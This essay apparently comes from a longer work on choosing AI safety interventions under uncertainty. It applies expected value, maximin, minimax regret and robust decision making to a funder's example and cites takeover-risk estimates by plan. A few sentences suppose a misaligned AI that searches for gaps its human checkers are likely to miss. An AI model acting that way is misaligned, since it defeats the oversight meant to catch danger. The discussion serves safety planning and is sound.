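*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) studies a similar kind of reasoning in voters. In one example, people choose between the status quo and an alternative that may be expensive. Everyone prefers the alternative if its cost is low and the status quo if its cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the rest think there is a 90% chance that it is high.

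Suppose an uninformed voter thinks the status quo is probably better than the alternative. Her vote matters only if it changes the result. If all the other uninformed voters choose the status quo, the result can be close only if the informed voters have chosen the alternative, which means the cost is low. She should therefore vote for the alternative. If every uninformed voter did this, the argument would reverse, so they do best to abstain and let the informed voters decide. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* reports an experiment in which people voted as if they understood this.

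Like the voter, a funder choosing between the package and the alarm can ignore the futures in which the choice makes no difference. But a voter whose vote is decisive learns something about the cost, because other people's votes depend on what they know. The funder learns nothing about the future from knowing that the package would help only in the worst one, so the credence in that future should stay at 20%. Voting is also free in the example, whereas the funder pays for the package in every future. The funder can therefore use the worst future alone to decide which measure to prefer, but not whether to buy it.

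However, other funders' decisions may be informative. The package needs this funder's money only if nobody else has paid for it. If better-informed funders have examined it and declined, that is evidence against it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer compare the voter's problem to an auction for an oil lease. Since every other bidder valued the lease at less, the winner should suspect that the price is too high.

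### Reasons for assuming the worst

AI safety researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. Some of their reasons support the belief that things will go badly, while others only justify preparing in case they do.

An intelligent opponent makes the worst case more likely. Suppose people check a misaligned AI system's plans for hidden dangers. If the system is cleverer than its checkers, it will look for a danger they are likely to miss, so a gap in their checks that would rarely be exposed by chance becomes a serious weakness. Closing most of the gaps may achieve little if the system can find one that remains.

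Training is different because it isn't aimed at producing a misaligned model. Most of the models it could produce may still be misaligned, but if half were well aligned, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting a good one. A method that makes misaligned models much rarer is therefore valuable even if it doesn't rule them out. Someone who treats training as an opponent might reject such a method.

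Many small dangers can also add up. If a hundred independent accidents each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Cryptographers assume that someone is intercepting every message, even though they don't think this is usually true. A code that keeps messages secret under that assumption will also work under easier conditions. Some AI researchers doubt that this approach suits their field, because strict worst-case assumptions often make machine learning problems impossible to solve. They would rather start from what they observe in real systems and hope that their solutions still work in harder cases.

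People may also prepare for bad futures because they can do more good there, which is why the funder is considering the package. If a critic objects that a neglectful leading developer is unlikely, the funder can agree and still buy the package, provided *p* is above 22.7%. An engineer who expects a misaligned system to search for gaps in its monitoring can't make the same concession, because the search makes even an unlikely gap dangerous. Choosing to prepare for the worst future should not make the funder think it more probable.

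### Where progress does the most good

One argument for preparing for bad futures starts from a simple model of success. Let *x* be the amount of progress in safety research minus the difficulty of the problem. The chance of avoiding disaster then follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The slope of the curve is the value of a little more progress, and differentiating gives:

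slope = P(success) × P(disaster)

The slope is greatest, at 0.25, where the chance of disaster is 50%. It is 0.09 where the chance is 10% or 90%, and only about 0.01 where it is 1% or 99%. If success is almost certain, there is little risk left to remove, and if disaster is almost certain, a little more progress will seldom be enough to prevent it.

Most people are unsure how difficult the problem is, so they must weight the slope in each possible future by that future's probability. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to futures where the risk of disaster is 1%, a 30% chance to futures where it is 50%, and a 10% chance to futures where it is 99%. The overall risk is 25.5%, but about 92% of the value of extra progress comes from the futures where the risk is 50%.

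This person should therefore work on futures that are worse than they expect, but not the very worst. By the same argument, someone who puts the overall risk above 50% should work on futures that are better than they expect. In this model, lowering the chance of disaster from 99% to 79% takes almost four times as much progress as lowering it from 50% to 30%. If the funder's worst future is close to certain disaster, the claim that crude software would remove a fifth of the harm needs a good explanation.

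The argument has met several objections. If everyone else is already working on futures where the risk is 50%, a newcomer might achieve more where it is 90%. But progress there is worth about a third as much (0.09 compared with 0.25), so the newcomer would have to make roughly three times as much progress with the same effort. Progress may also be easier where the risk is 10%, which would be a reason to prefer those futures. Finally, the choice of target may matter less than the curve suggests, because researchers trained to deal with one future, and the organisations that employ them, can usually help in another.

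### Early and late arrival

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) quantifies the first of these objections. It compares safety work for a future in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone at the time thought the later arrival much more likely. But if AI came early, fewer people would have had time to work on the problem, so each extra piece of work might add more.

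His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so doubling the work always adds about the same amount. The value of one more unit is therefore inversely proportional to the total, *r*. If *p* is the probability of each arrival time and *n* is how relevant present work will turn out to be, the ratio of the values is:

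value(early)/value(late) = *p*(early)/*p*(late) × *n*(early)/*n*(late) × *r*(late)/*r*(early)

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio. Their median estimates were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. The product of these medians implies that work for an early arrival is about 3.3 times as valuable as work for a later one.

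The first model treats the amount of future work as fixed, but research done today may attract more researchers. In a second model, each problem's total work grows exponentially, so a 1% increase now is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. Past work replaces total work in the formula, and the relevance term drops out. The median estimate for past work was 3, so the result is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. Under this model, work for a late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work for an early one.

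Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth probably lay between them. The individual estimates also varied so widely that the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 when the lowest are combined and about 153 when the highest are. He concluded only that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude better than the other and that people might be doing too little to prepare for an early arrival.

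The same formula can compare the funder's two futures. A 20% credence in the worst future makes it a quarter as likely as the better one. If developers in the better future do ten times as much safety work, an extra unit of work aimed at the worst future has 2.5 times the expected value of one aimed at the better future. But if a neglectful developer makes only a fifth as much use of that unit, it has half the expected value, and the better future is again the better target.

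The formula is unreliable if almost nobody is working on a problem, because it assigns almost infinite value to the first hour of work. Cotton-Barratt warned that the conclusions could change if returns diminish at a different rate.

He also suspected that people avoid work on unlikely futures because they hate looking silly. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving early, a researcher who spends twenty years preparing for it will probably seem to have wasted them. The funder faces a similar problem, because the package will turn out to be useless in 80% of cases. It can still be a good purchase, but the funder may find that hard to explain to a board.

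### How hard people try

Futures also differ in how much developers and governments are willing to do. Ryan Greenblatt sets out five levels of political will. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders them as follows:

- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
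- **Plan C:** The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, and then hands work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily.
- **Plan D:** The company as a whole does little, but a small team inside it has some computing power to reduce the risk.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a serious effort.

The 7% risk mentioned earlier is his estimate for Plan A. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E.

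Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, based on how likely each plan is and how much risk remains under it. The logistic curve alone wouldn't justify putting Plan D ahead of Plan E, because its slope at 75% risk is 0.19, not far below the maximum of 0.25. But under Plan E, hardly anyone at the company would use the results of safety research, so Greenblatt thinks people should respond to Plan E by building political will. On his figures, turning Plan E into Plan D would lower the risk by about 30 percentage points.

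More detailed estimates accompany the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from July 2026 that Greenblatt co-wrote. It labels its plans with similar letters, but the plans differ somewhat from his earlier ones, and there is no Plan E. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports how likely five of the scenario's authors think each plan is. It also reports estimates by one of the five, Eli Lifland, of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under each plan. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures.

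The last column multiplies the midpoint of each estimated range by the slope of the logistic curve. The result is the number of percentage points that one unit of progress under that plan would lower the overall risk by.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Value of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 1.8 |
| B: sabotage China to gain time | 8–15% | 50% | 2.9 |
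| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 4.1 |
| C: leading company uses up some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 3.6 |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25–50% | 25% | 7.0 |

Progress is most valuable under Plan D, even though the slope is lowest there, because Plan D is by far the most likely. Progress under the two versions of Plan C combined is worth slightly more, at 7.7. The result doesn't depend on Lifland's pessimism about Plan D. If the risk under that plan were 45%, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate for his own Plan D, progress there would be worth 9.3. These calculations support Greenblatt's recommendation, but they assume that a unit of progress is equally easy to make and apply under every plan. Under Plan D, a few overworked people would have to apply it.

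The funder's neglectful developer could fit Plan D, where a small team could install the package, or Plan E, where there may be nobody to install it. If half of the worst futures resemble Plan E and the package does nothing in those, its average benefit falls from 20 units to 10. The data-centre alarm, with 12 units, is then better. Neither would be worth buying at a credence of 20%, because even the alarm still needs a credence of 36% to beat the broad measure.

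### Futures that effort can change

Some people who work on AI policy recommend focusing on "affectable worlds", futures in which people's choices make the most difference. In their view, these are the intermediate futures, in which alignment won't happen by itself but a determined, realistic effort would achieve it. Extra effort is largely wasted if alignment is easy. If it is intractable, the remaining remedy is to halt AI development, which needs an international agreement that is hard to reach and enforce.

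One version of the argument uses this formula:

expected value = P(future) × value of the intervention in that future × tractability

The formula is correct if "value" means the good a successful intervention would do and "tractability" means its chance of success. But the value of an intervention in a given future usually means its average result there, which already includes the chance of failure. Multiplying by tractability would then count that chance twice.

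Counting tractability twice can reverse a decision. Suppose success would be worth 100 units in either of two futures. The moderate future has a 30% probability, and an intervention there would succeed half the time. The severe future has a 60% probability, and an intervention there would succeed 30% of the time. The expected value is 15 units for the moderate future and 18 for the severe one. Multiplying by the chance of success a second time changes these figures to 7.5 and 5.4, and the moderate future wrongly seems the better target.

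The funder could make the same mistake with the package. Its 20 units already average over the cases in which it works and those in which it doesn't. If it works half the time, halving the 20 units to 10 would count the chance of failure twice, and a funder with a 30% credence in the worst future would wrongly reject the package.

Effort is worthwhile in "tractable" futures almost by definition, because those are the futures in which it succeeds. The funder still has to find out how likely those futures are and which measures would work in them. A halt to AI development may be hard to achieve, but it could be worth pursuing if it would prevent a very large harm in a fairly likely future.

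### Betting on unlikely good futures

People can also prepare for unlikely good luck instead of the worst case. In the main scenario of *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence (AI better than the best human experts in every field) from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction" but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

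People can work toward Plan A by making an agreement more likely. Lifland estimates that the chance of avoiding a takeover is 47 percentage points higher under Plan A than under Plan D. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would therefore lower the overall risk by 0.47 points. If Plan D has a 37.5% chance of happening, safety researchers could achieve the same reduction by lowering the risk under Plan D by about 1.25 points. It isn't obvious which would be easier.

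People can also prepare for a possible agreement by developing the equipment each country would need to check what the other's data centres were doing. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology would take one to two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions. Like the monitoring package, this equipment might never be used. The probability of an agreement therefore affects whether to develop it, but not which of two equally expensive designs to choose.

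Alexander defends such preparation with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that political change happens in crises and favours those who already have a plausible plan. A government that suddenly wanted an agreement might not have two years to wait for the equipment. The reasoning is the same as for preparing now and acting on a trigger, although here the trigger is a welcome development.

Betting on a good future becomes dangerous when the planner makes many convenient assumptions. The scenario assumes that the US government is wise, though it covers in more detail whether China would agree. The countries must also find almost all the existing AI chips, maintain the agreement for about a decade, and contain AI systems as capable as the most brilliant people. If four such conditions were independent and each had a 60% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be only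 13%. A fifth condition would reduce it to 8%. The true figure could be higher, because a government wise enough to make the agreement might also be good at enforcing it. But a planner who assumes each condition whenever the plan needs it could spend years preparing for a future that has almost no chance of happening.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests looking for the paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions. This would expose some fragile plans, but a plan with fewer conditions isn't always more likely to work. Again assuming independence, a plan that needs two conditions with a 30% chance each has a 9% chance of working, while one that needs four conditions with an 80% chance each has a 41% chance.

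People who want to bet on luck may also disagree about what kind of luck to prepare for. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader agreed that it was best to prepare for a sudden surge of political will. But he thought Plan A would waste it, because researchers could still discover an algorithm that makes AI dangerous on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict what researchers may publish, whereas Plan A requires most research to be public.

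Even the scenario's authors differ by a factor of five on how likely Plan A is. If the equipment were worth developing only at a probability above 10%, an author who gives Plan A 15% should fund it and one who gives it 3% should not, even if they agree on the rest of the calculation.

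## Choosing when no probability can be defended

Nobody can check the funder's 20% estimate for the worst future against a record of similar cases. Someone else might say 5% or 40% with as much justification. If the funder can't defend any single figure, a calculation based on one does little to settle which intervention to choose.

A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth having even at the bottom of that range. Similarly, the funder can decide using a range of probabilities if all of it lies on one side of the break-even probability of 22.7%. A range of 5% to 40% doesn't settle the decision because it includes probabilities on both sides of break-even.

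The funder could treat all futures as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how the funder lists them, even if nothing about AI changes. Two levels of difficulty and two levels of care make four futures, so the worst one has a 25% probability and the package is ahead by half a unit. With three levels of care there are six futures, so the worst one has a probability of about 17% and the broad measure is ahead by 1.3 units.

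### Four ways to find the worst result

Decision theorists have proposed several rules that don't require a single probability. The table applies four of them to the funder's invented figures. All four rank options by their worst result, but they measure results differently.

| What the funder compares | Monitoring package | Broad measure | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst total outcome | −80 | −97 | Package |
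| Smallest gain over doing nothing | −2 | +3 | Broad measure |
| Largest regret | 5 | 17 | Package |
| Lowest expected outcome, for credences from 5% to 40% | −33.2 | −37 | Package |

The *maximin* rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Every option does worse in the worst future than in the better one, so a funder who applies maximin to total outcomes compares the options only in the worst future and buys the package.

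The funder could instead apply maximin to the difference the money makes. The 100 units of harm that would happen anyway then no longer affect the comparison. The broad measure gains 3 units whatever happens, whereas the package might waste 2, so the funder buys the broad measure.

*Regret* is the gap, in a given future, between the result of the chosen option and the best possible result. The package has a regret of 5 units in the better future, and the broad measure has a regret of 17 in the worst one. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the package.

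The last row uses *maxmin expected utility*, a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. The funder works out each option's expected outcome at every credence in the range and judges the option by the lowest. Here every option's lowest expected outcome is at 40%, so a funder with a range of 5% to 40% makes the same choice as one whose credence is 40%. If the top of the range were 20%, the funder would buy the broad measure. The funder therefore has to defend the highest credence worth taking seriously instead of a single best estimate, which may be no easier.

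### The difference one makes

Many donors would naturally ask what difference their own money makes. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this can lead them away from benevolence, the wish for the world to be better. They imagine a man, Jon, who hears of a landslide. If it is severe, his help will save six people, and fourteen will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two, and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe, because he would then save more people. A funder who has bought the monitoring package could make the same mistake and hope for the worst future, because the package does good only in that future.

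Jon's hope does no harm, since he would help in either case. A donor's concern for the difference they make personally is a more serious problem when combined with caution. Suppose one funder can pay for a measure that gains 10 units if the safety problem is hard and loses 2 if it is easy. Another can pay for a measure that gains 10 if the problem is easy and loses 2 if it is hard. Each could instead buy a safe measure that gains 1 unit. If both apply maximin to the difference they make personally, they choose the safe measures, and the world gains 2 units. If both had taken the risk, the world would have gained 8 for certain. Greaves and colleagues call this kind of result collective defeat.

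Such a donor may also turn down the better gamble. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and doing nothing leads to 0 in the first and 10 in the second. Another option leads to 11 in the first and 0 in the second. Both choices carry an even chance of 0, but the second option offers an even chance of 11 instead of 10. In the second future, however, it leaves the world 10 units worse off than doing nothing would, so a donor who is cautious about the difference they make refuses it.

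The choice of baseline is a further problem. *Better difference-making views* objects that this kind of caution favors a default option and may lead to general inaction, because almost any action could backfire. A funder who already pays for the broad measure would risk losing 5 units by switching to the package, and one who already pays for the package would risk losing 17 by switching to the broad measure. If both apply maximin to the difference a switch would make, neither will switch, even though they face the same futures with the same figures.

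Someone who maximises expected value avoids this problem, because subtracting the result of doing nothing lowers every option's expected value by the same amount. Without probabilities, the funder has to decide whether to be cautious about how the world turns out or about how much difference their own actions make. Greaves and colleagues give good reasons to be cautious about how the world turns out, and if they are right, the case for the broad measure in the second row of the table is weak.

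### Dividing the budget

The economist Charles Manski prefers minimax regret to maximin. As Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, explains, a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every future considered. He also shows that a planner who can divide a budget or a population between two options should usually do so. If *M*(A) is the most by which option A could beat B, and *M*(B) is the most by which B could beat A, the share for B that minimises the largest regret is:

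share for B = *M*(B)/(*M*(A) + *M*(B))

The package could beat the broad measure by 17 units or lose to it by 5, so its share of the money is 17/22, or 77%. If each measure's effect is proportional to the money spent on it, this split gives the funder a regret of about 3.9 units in both futures, compared with a maximum of 5 for spending everything on the package. At a credence of 20%, the expected outcome of the split is only about half a unit below that of the broad measure alone.

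Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which, and giving a patient both is fatal. A health agency that gives each treatment to half the population is certain to save half, while an agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves all or none. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

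The argument for dividing patients between treatments is stronger if people fall ill in two waves, because doctors can learn from the first wave which treatment works. Manski applies the same idea to a school programme. Pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average without it, and could complete anything from 0 to 4 with it, so at first about a third should take part. As results come in and the possible range narrows, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%.

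The funder would learn less, because funding both measures wouldn't show which future is coming. A trial might show how many developers would install the package. If it showed that the package could remove at most 10 units of harm instead of 20, its share would fall to 7/12, or 58%.

Software is also harder to divide than patients, because three quarters of a monitoring package may detect nothing. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) limits its result to cases without large fixed costs. If an unfinished package did no good, dividing the budget would raise the largest regret to more than 19 units, which is worse than spending everything on either measure.

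Another awkward property of minimax regret is that an option the funder rejects can change the choice between the others. Suppose the funder is also offered a medical project with an outcome of +20 in the better future and −105 in the worst one. The package now falls 22 units short of the best option in the better future, and the broad measure falls 17 short in both. The medical project falls 25 short in the worst future, so a funder following the rule would reject it. But adding it to the list changes the funder's choice from the package to the broad measure.

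### When the worst case should decide

A more obvious weakness of maximin is that it can accept a large loss in a better future for a small gain in the worst one. Suppose a measure improves the worst future from −100 to −99 but makes the better one worse by 50 units, and the only alternative is to do nothing. A funder who applies maximin to total outcomes would buy it. A funder who maximizes expected value would buy it only if the worst future were more than 98% likely. A funder who uses minimax regret would not buy it, because buying could turn out 50 units worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out only 1 unit worse than buying.

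Evidence also makes no difference to a funder who follows maximin, as long as the worst future remains possible, but a funder who follows minimax regret can use it. For example, the disbanding of the safety team is a signal with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If waiting for this signal loses nothing, the funder minimizes the largest expected regret by spending the whole budget on the package if the team is disbanded and 56% of it if not. This lowers the largest expected regret from 3.9 units to 3.0, without the funder having to estimate how likely the worst future is.

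The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to identify the cases in which maximin is reasonable anyway. He offers a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or earns you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second seems wiser. Gardiner takes three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
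- The chooser cares little about any gain beyond what maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options could have results that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

The monitoring package meets some of these conditions. The threat is at least credible, the funder has no reliable probability, and giving up 5 units in the better future is a small sacrifice next to a loss of 97. But Rawls had in mind someone who can secure a tolerable minimum by choosing the safe option, and the package only improves the worst future from −100 to −80. If −80 is also intolerable, the funder risks disaster either way, and Gardiner's argument supports the package less strongly. A complete halt to AI development might secure a tolerable minimum, but it could sacrifice so much medical and economic progress that it would be hard to claim the chooser cares little about the gains.

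Of the four objections to maximin that Sunstein discusses, he considers the weakest to be that Gardiner's conditions cover only trivial cases, since nobody needs a special rule to accept a precaution that costs almost nothing. He replies that disputed precautions usually have real costs, so the harder question is whether to follow maximin when it is expensive. Some economists say that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this because it assumes that the chooser knows the odds and ignores them. Others, following Milton Friedman, say that true uncertainty doesn't exist, since people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

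The objection he finds strongest is that regulators can usually give at least a rough range of probabilities. He accepts this, but thinks there are exceptions. He also warns that maximin can ruin people who face many dangers. Someone who pays to remove one potential catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left for a very serious danger with a 90% chance of occurring.

Sunstein therefore asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much people would lose by avoiding the worse one. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would mean banning it, which is foolish if the country can easily bear the loss. By the same test, the package looks reasonable, because it gives up 5 units to improve the worst case by 17 more than the broad measure does. The measure that gives up 50 units to gain 1 looks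 unreasonable.

A funder who is persuaded by 17 against 5 is choosing as if the worst future were more than 22.7% likely, even though the comparison appears to need no probability. Sunstein could answer that any choice implies such a number, and that the funder need not have relied on it. That answer is fair when the sizes are very unequal. But a funder who is also confident that the worst future is less than 5% likely should still refuse the package, however the sizes compare.

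### Testing policies against many futures

In *robust decision making*, a method that Lempert and others developed at RAND, choosing a rule matters less than finding a better policy. Analysts first list the aims, the available policies and everything uncertain that could affect the results. They then use a computer to work out how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, without claiming which are likely. Next, they look for conditions the failures share, such as a dry decade together with fast population growth, change the policy to deal with those conditions, and test it again. People discuss how plausible the remaining failures are only at the end, when they know which conditions matter.

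Suppose the package removes 20 units of harm in the worst future if someone at the neglectful developer installs it, and wastes 2 units otherwise. The funder also considers a third policy of spending 1 unit on preparation and waiting a year, then buying the package if the safety team has been disbanded and the broad measure if not. The table gives the regret of each policy.

| Future | Package now | Broad measure now | Prepare and wait |
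|---|---|---|---|
| Worst, with warning, package installed | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Worst, no warning, package installed | 0 | 17 | 18 |
| Worst, with warning, package not installed | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Worst, no warning, package not installed | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Better, false alarm | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Better, no false alarm | 5 | 0 | 1 |

If the funder counts a regret above 10 as failure, the broad measure fails whenever the worst future comes and the developer would have installed the package. Preparing and waiting fails in the same circumstances, but only if no warning comes. The funder could revise the prepare-and-wait policy by paying 1 more unit for a rough version of the software that is finished whatever happens. If the rough version removes 10 units of harm when a developer installs it, the policy's largest regret falls from 18 to 9.

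Whether the method undervalues measures that help in only one future depends on what counts as failure. The package never fails if the limit is 10, but if the limit is 4, it fails in four of the six futures, while the broad measure fails in only two. An analyst who counted failures at that lower limit would prefer the broad measure, although its failures are more than three times as large as the package's. Counting also gives every future the same weight, which brings back the problem of how to list the futures.

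A measure that looks poor by itself can still be valuable in a robust plan if it helps in the future where everything else fails. The funder should therefore test combinations of measures, including those that other funders already pay for.

The method is harder to use for AI policy than for water supply. Hydrologists have tested models that predict shortages from rainfall and reservoir size. Researchers don't agree on any model that predicts the chance of disaster from a safety policy and a level of technical difficulty, so a thousand simulated futures might only reflect the analyst's assumptions. The exercise can still show which of those assumptions matter. In the funder's table, the answer depends on whether anyone will install the package and whether there will be a warning.

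Analysts must also decide which futures to include, because under minimax regret a single far-fetched future with an enormous possible regret could determine the choice. Excluding that future as too far-fetched avoids this, but doing so is itself a judgement of probability.

### Policies for more than one worldview

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust probability estimates of AI catastrophe because, unlike an insurer's estimates, they have no proper basis in data. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will spread and do harm much as earlier technologies did, and that people can keep it under control. They admit that they can't be certain, so they recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more *resilient* (better able to withstand harm and recover from it). They warn that drastic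 measures adopted because superintelligence would be hard to control would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the essay *AI as Normal Technology* lists four kinds of resilience measure. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society, the second builds the technical and political capacity that defences need, and the third helps however AI develops. The fourth helps only if AI remains under human control, which is the opposite condition from the monitoring package. So even a programme designed to hold up if its authors are wrong includes some measures that help in only one kind of future.

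The case for a policy is stronger if people with opposing views of AI support it. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says that their policy conclusions may be correct, because the West must not slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack. This agreement is encouraging but limited, because the two sides might disagree about any policy that did slow AI down.

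Kapoor has since argued against "extraordinary" government intervention. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, who disagrees with him, Kapoor objects that such interventions restrict activity because of harms that have not yet occurred, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. None of these objections applies to software that a company may install or ignore. A measure that helps only in the worst future need not be drastic, and someone who believes that AI is a normal technology gives up only 5 units by choosing the package over the broad measure.

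The opposing objection is that policies everyone can accept may do too little if the pessimists are right. The broad measure improves the worst future by only 3 units out of 100. Defence may also be much harder than attack in some fields, notably biological weapons, so resilience could fail where people need it most.

### Several routes to safety

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make that last point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of the present course. They describe four ways in which countries might respond to advanced AI:

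- **Off Switch and Halt:** Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project:** The US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** Private companies continue with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** Countries hold back because rivals threaten to disrupt their projects.

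They rate each response on four dangers.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world becomes stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. On these ratings, Off Switch and Halt is at least as good as every other response in every column, so ranking it first requires no probabilities or weights for the four dangers. But the ratings are judgements by people who already believe a halt is necessary. They also leave out the difficulty of achieving a halt and the delay to AI's benefits, both of which Barnett and Scher list as drawbacks.

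Barnett and Scher's proposal is more robust than the table suggests, because countries could build the off switch, the technical and legal means to halt, without deciding to halt. They argue that these means would also help against terrorism and other threats, so even people who aren't worried about misaligned AI would have some reason to want them. They also study how the world could move to an off switch from each of the other three responses. A government that started with a national project and found it too dangerous would then still have that option.

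A plan with several routes is safer than one with a single route only if the routes don't fail together. Suppose a plan has three independent routes, each with a 40% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. Now suppose that all three need a cooperative government, which has a 50% chance of existing, and that if it exists, each route has an independent 80% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 50%.

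Google's 2025 safety plan tries to provide separate routes to safety by training models not to pursue misaligned aims and adding controls meant to limit the harm if the training fails. Both still depend on Google taking care. The monitoring package depends instead on a neglectful company being willing to install it, which may be a fragile condition. The data-centre alarm needs no help from the developer, so its 12 units may understate how much it adds to an existing set of plans.

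### Futures missing from the list

All these methods start from a list of futures, and the list may leave out the ones that matter most. Some critics of long-term planning conclude that people can't say whether an intervention does more good than harm. In their view, a planner should include a *catch-all* for every future nobody has thought of, and there are very few limits on what the planner can reasonably assume about it. The futures people do think of are also a biased sample, since people are more likely to notice those that are interesting or that their friends discuss. These critics say the planner should suspend judgement if an intervention looks better on some reasonable assumptions about the catch-all and worse on others.

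The critics apply the argument to research on controlling misaligned AI, the field the monitoring package belongs to. In one of their examples, the research makes permanent rule by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and permanent rule by benevolent humans 1 point more likely. The research does good on balance if the future under benevolent humans is worth 2 units and the one under rogue AI 0.7, but it does harm if the future under benevolent humans is worth only 0.2. The critics argue that nobody knows enough about the distant future to rule out 0.2, though most people would find it strangely low.

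A less extreme version can still change the funder's choice. At a credence of 30%, the package's expected outcome is 1.6 units better than the broad measure's. If the funder sets aside a 10% probability for missing futures, the remaining futures contribute only 1.44 units to that advantage. If the package does 15 units worse than the broad measure in the missing futures, the expected loss there is 1.5 units, so the broad measure is better overall.

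Decision rules that don't use probabilities are also vulnerable to futures missing from the list, and may be more so. Under minimax regret, a single missing future in which the package fell 18 units short of the best option would reverse the choice, however improbable that future was. A funder who follows maximin has to be sure that the list contains the worst outcome of every option.

One reply is that if capable people have tried hard to imagine how the package could backfire and found only contrived stories, a serious danger is less likely than it seemed before they looked. Also, missing futures matter only if they affect the two measures differently.

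*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make the search systematic. The method is based on American terrorism insurance, in which the government sends insurers detailed stories of attacks that have never happened. In one case, the government asks each insurer to estimate its losses from a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

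For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story of a catastrophe and send it to experienced underwriters, who would estimate its probability and the damage. The underwriters would also revise their estimates of harms that had already occurred. The agency would combine the figures, publish them with the story and start another story. Each round gets people to imagine some events they hadn't imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, and they want the stories to show what could have prevented the disaster. They expect the process to reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, since a vague threat may seem less likely once someone has to spell out each step.

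The procedure would lengthen the funder's list, but Carpenter and colleagues concede that it can't remove deep ambiguity. Underwriters have no claims history for AI catastrophes, so their figures may be no easier to defend than the funder's 20%. The writers may also share the biases that made the original list incomplete.

The funder could measure whether the search is still finding anything new. Statisticians estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind from the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once. If the writers have produced 40 stories of how the package might backfire, and four describe something that no other story does, the chance that the next story will be new is about 10%. This estimate covers only what these writers will think of next, and the package may backfire in ways they would not think of. But if new stories keep repeating known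 dangers and none changes the ranking of the two measures, the funder has more reason to rely on the list than when it contained only two futures.

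## Interventions for a future of neglect, and their costs in better ones

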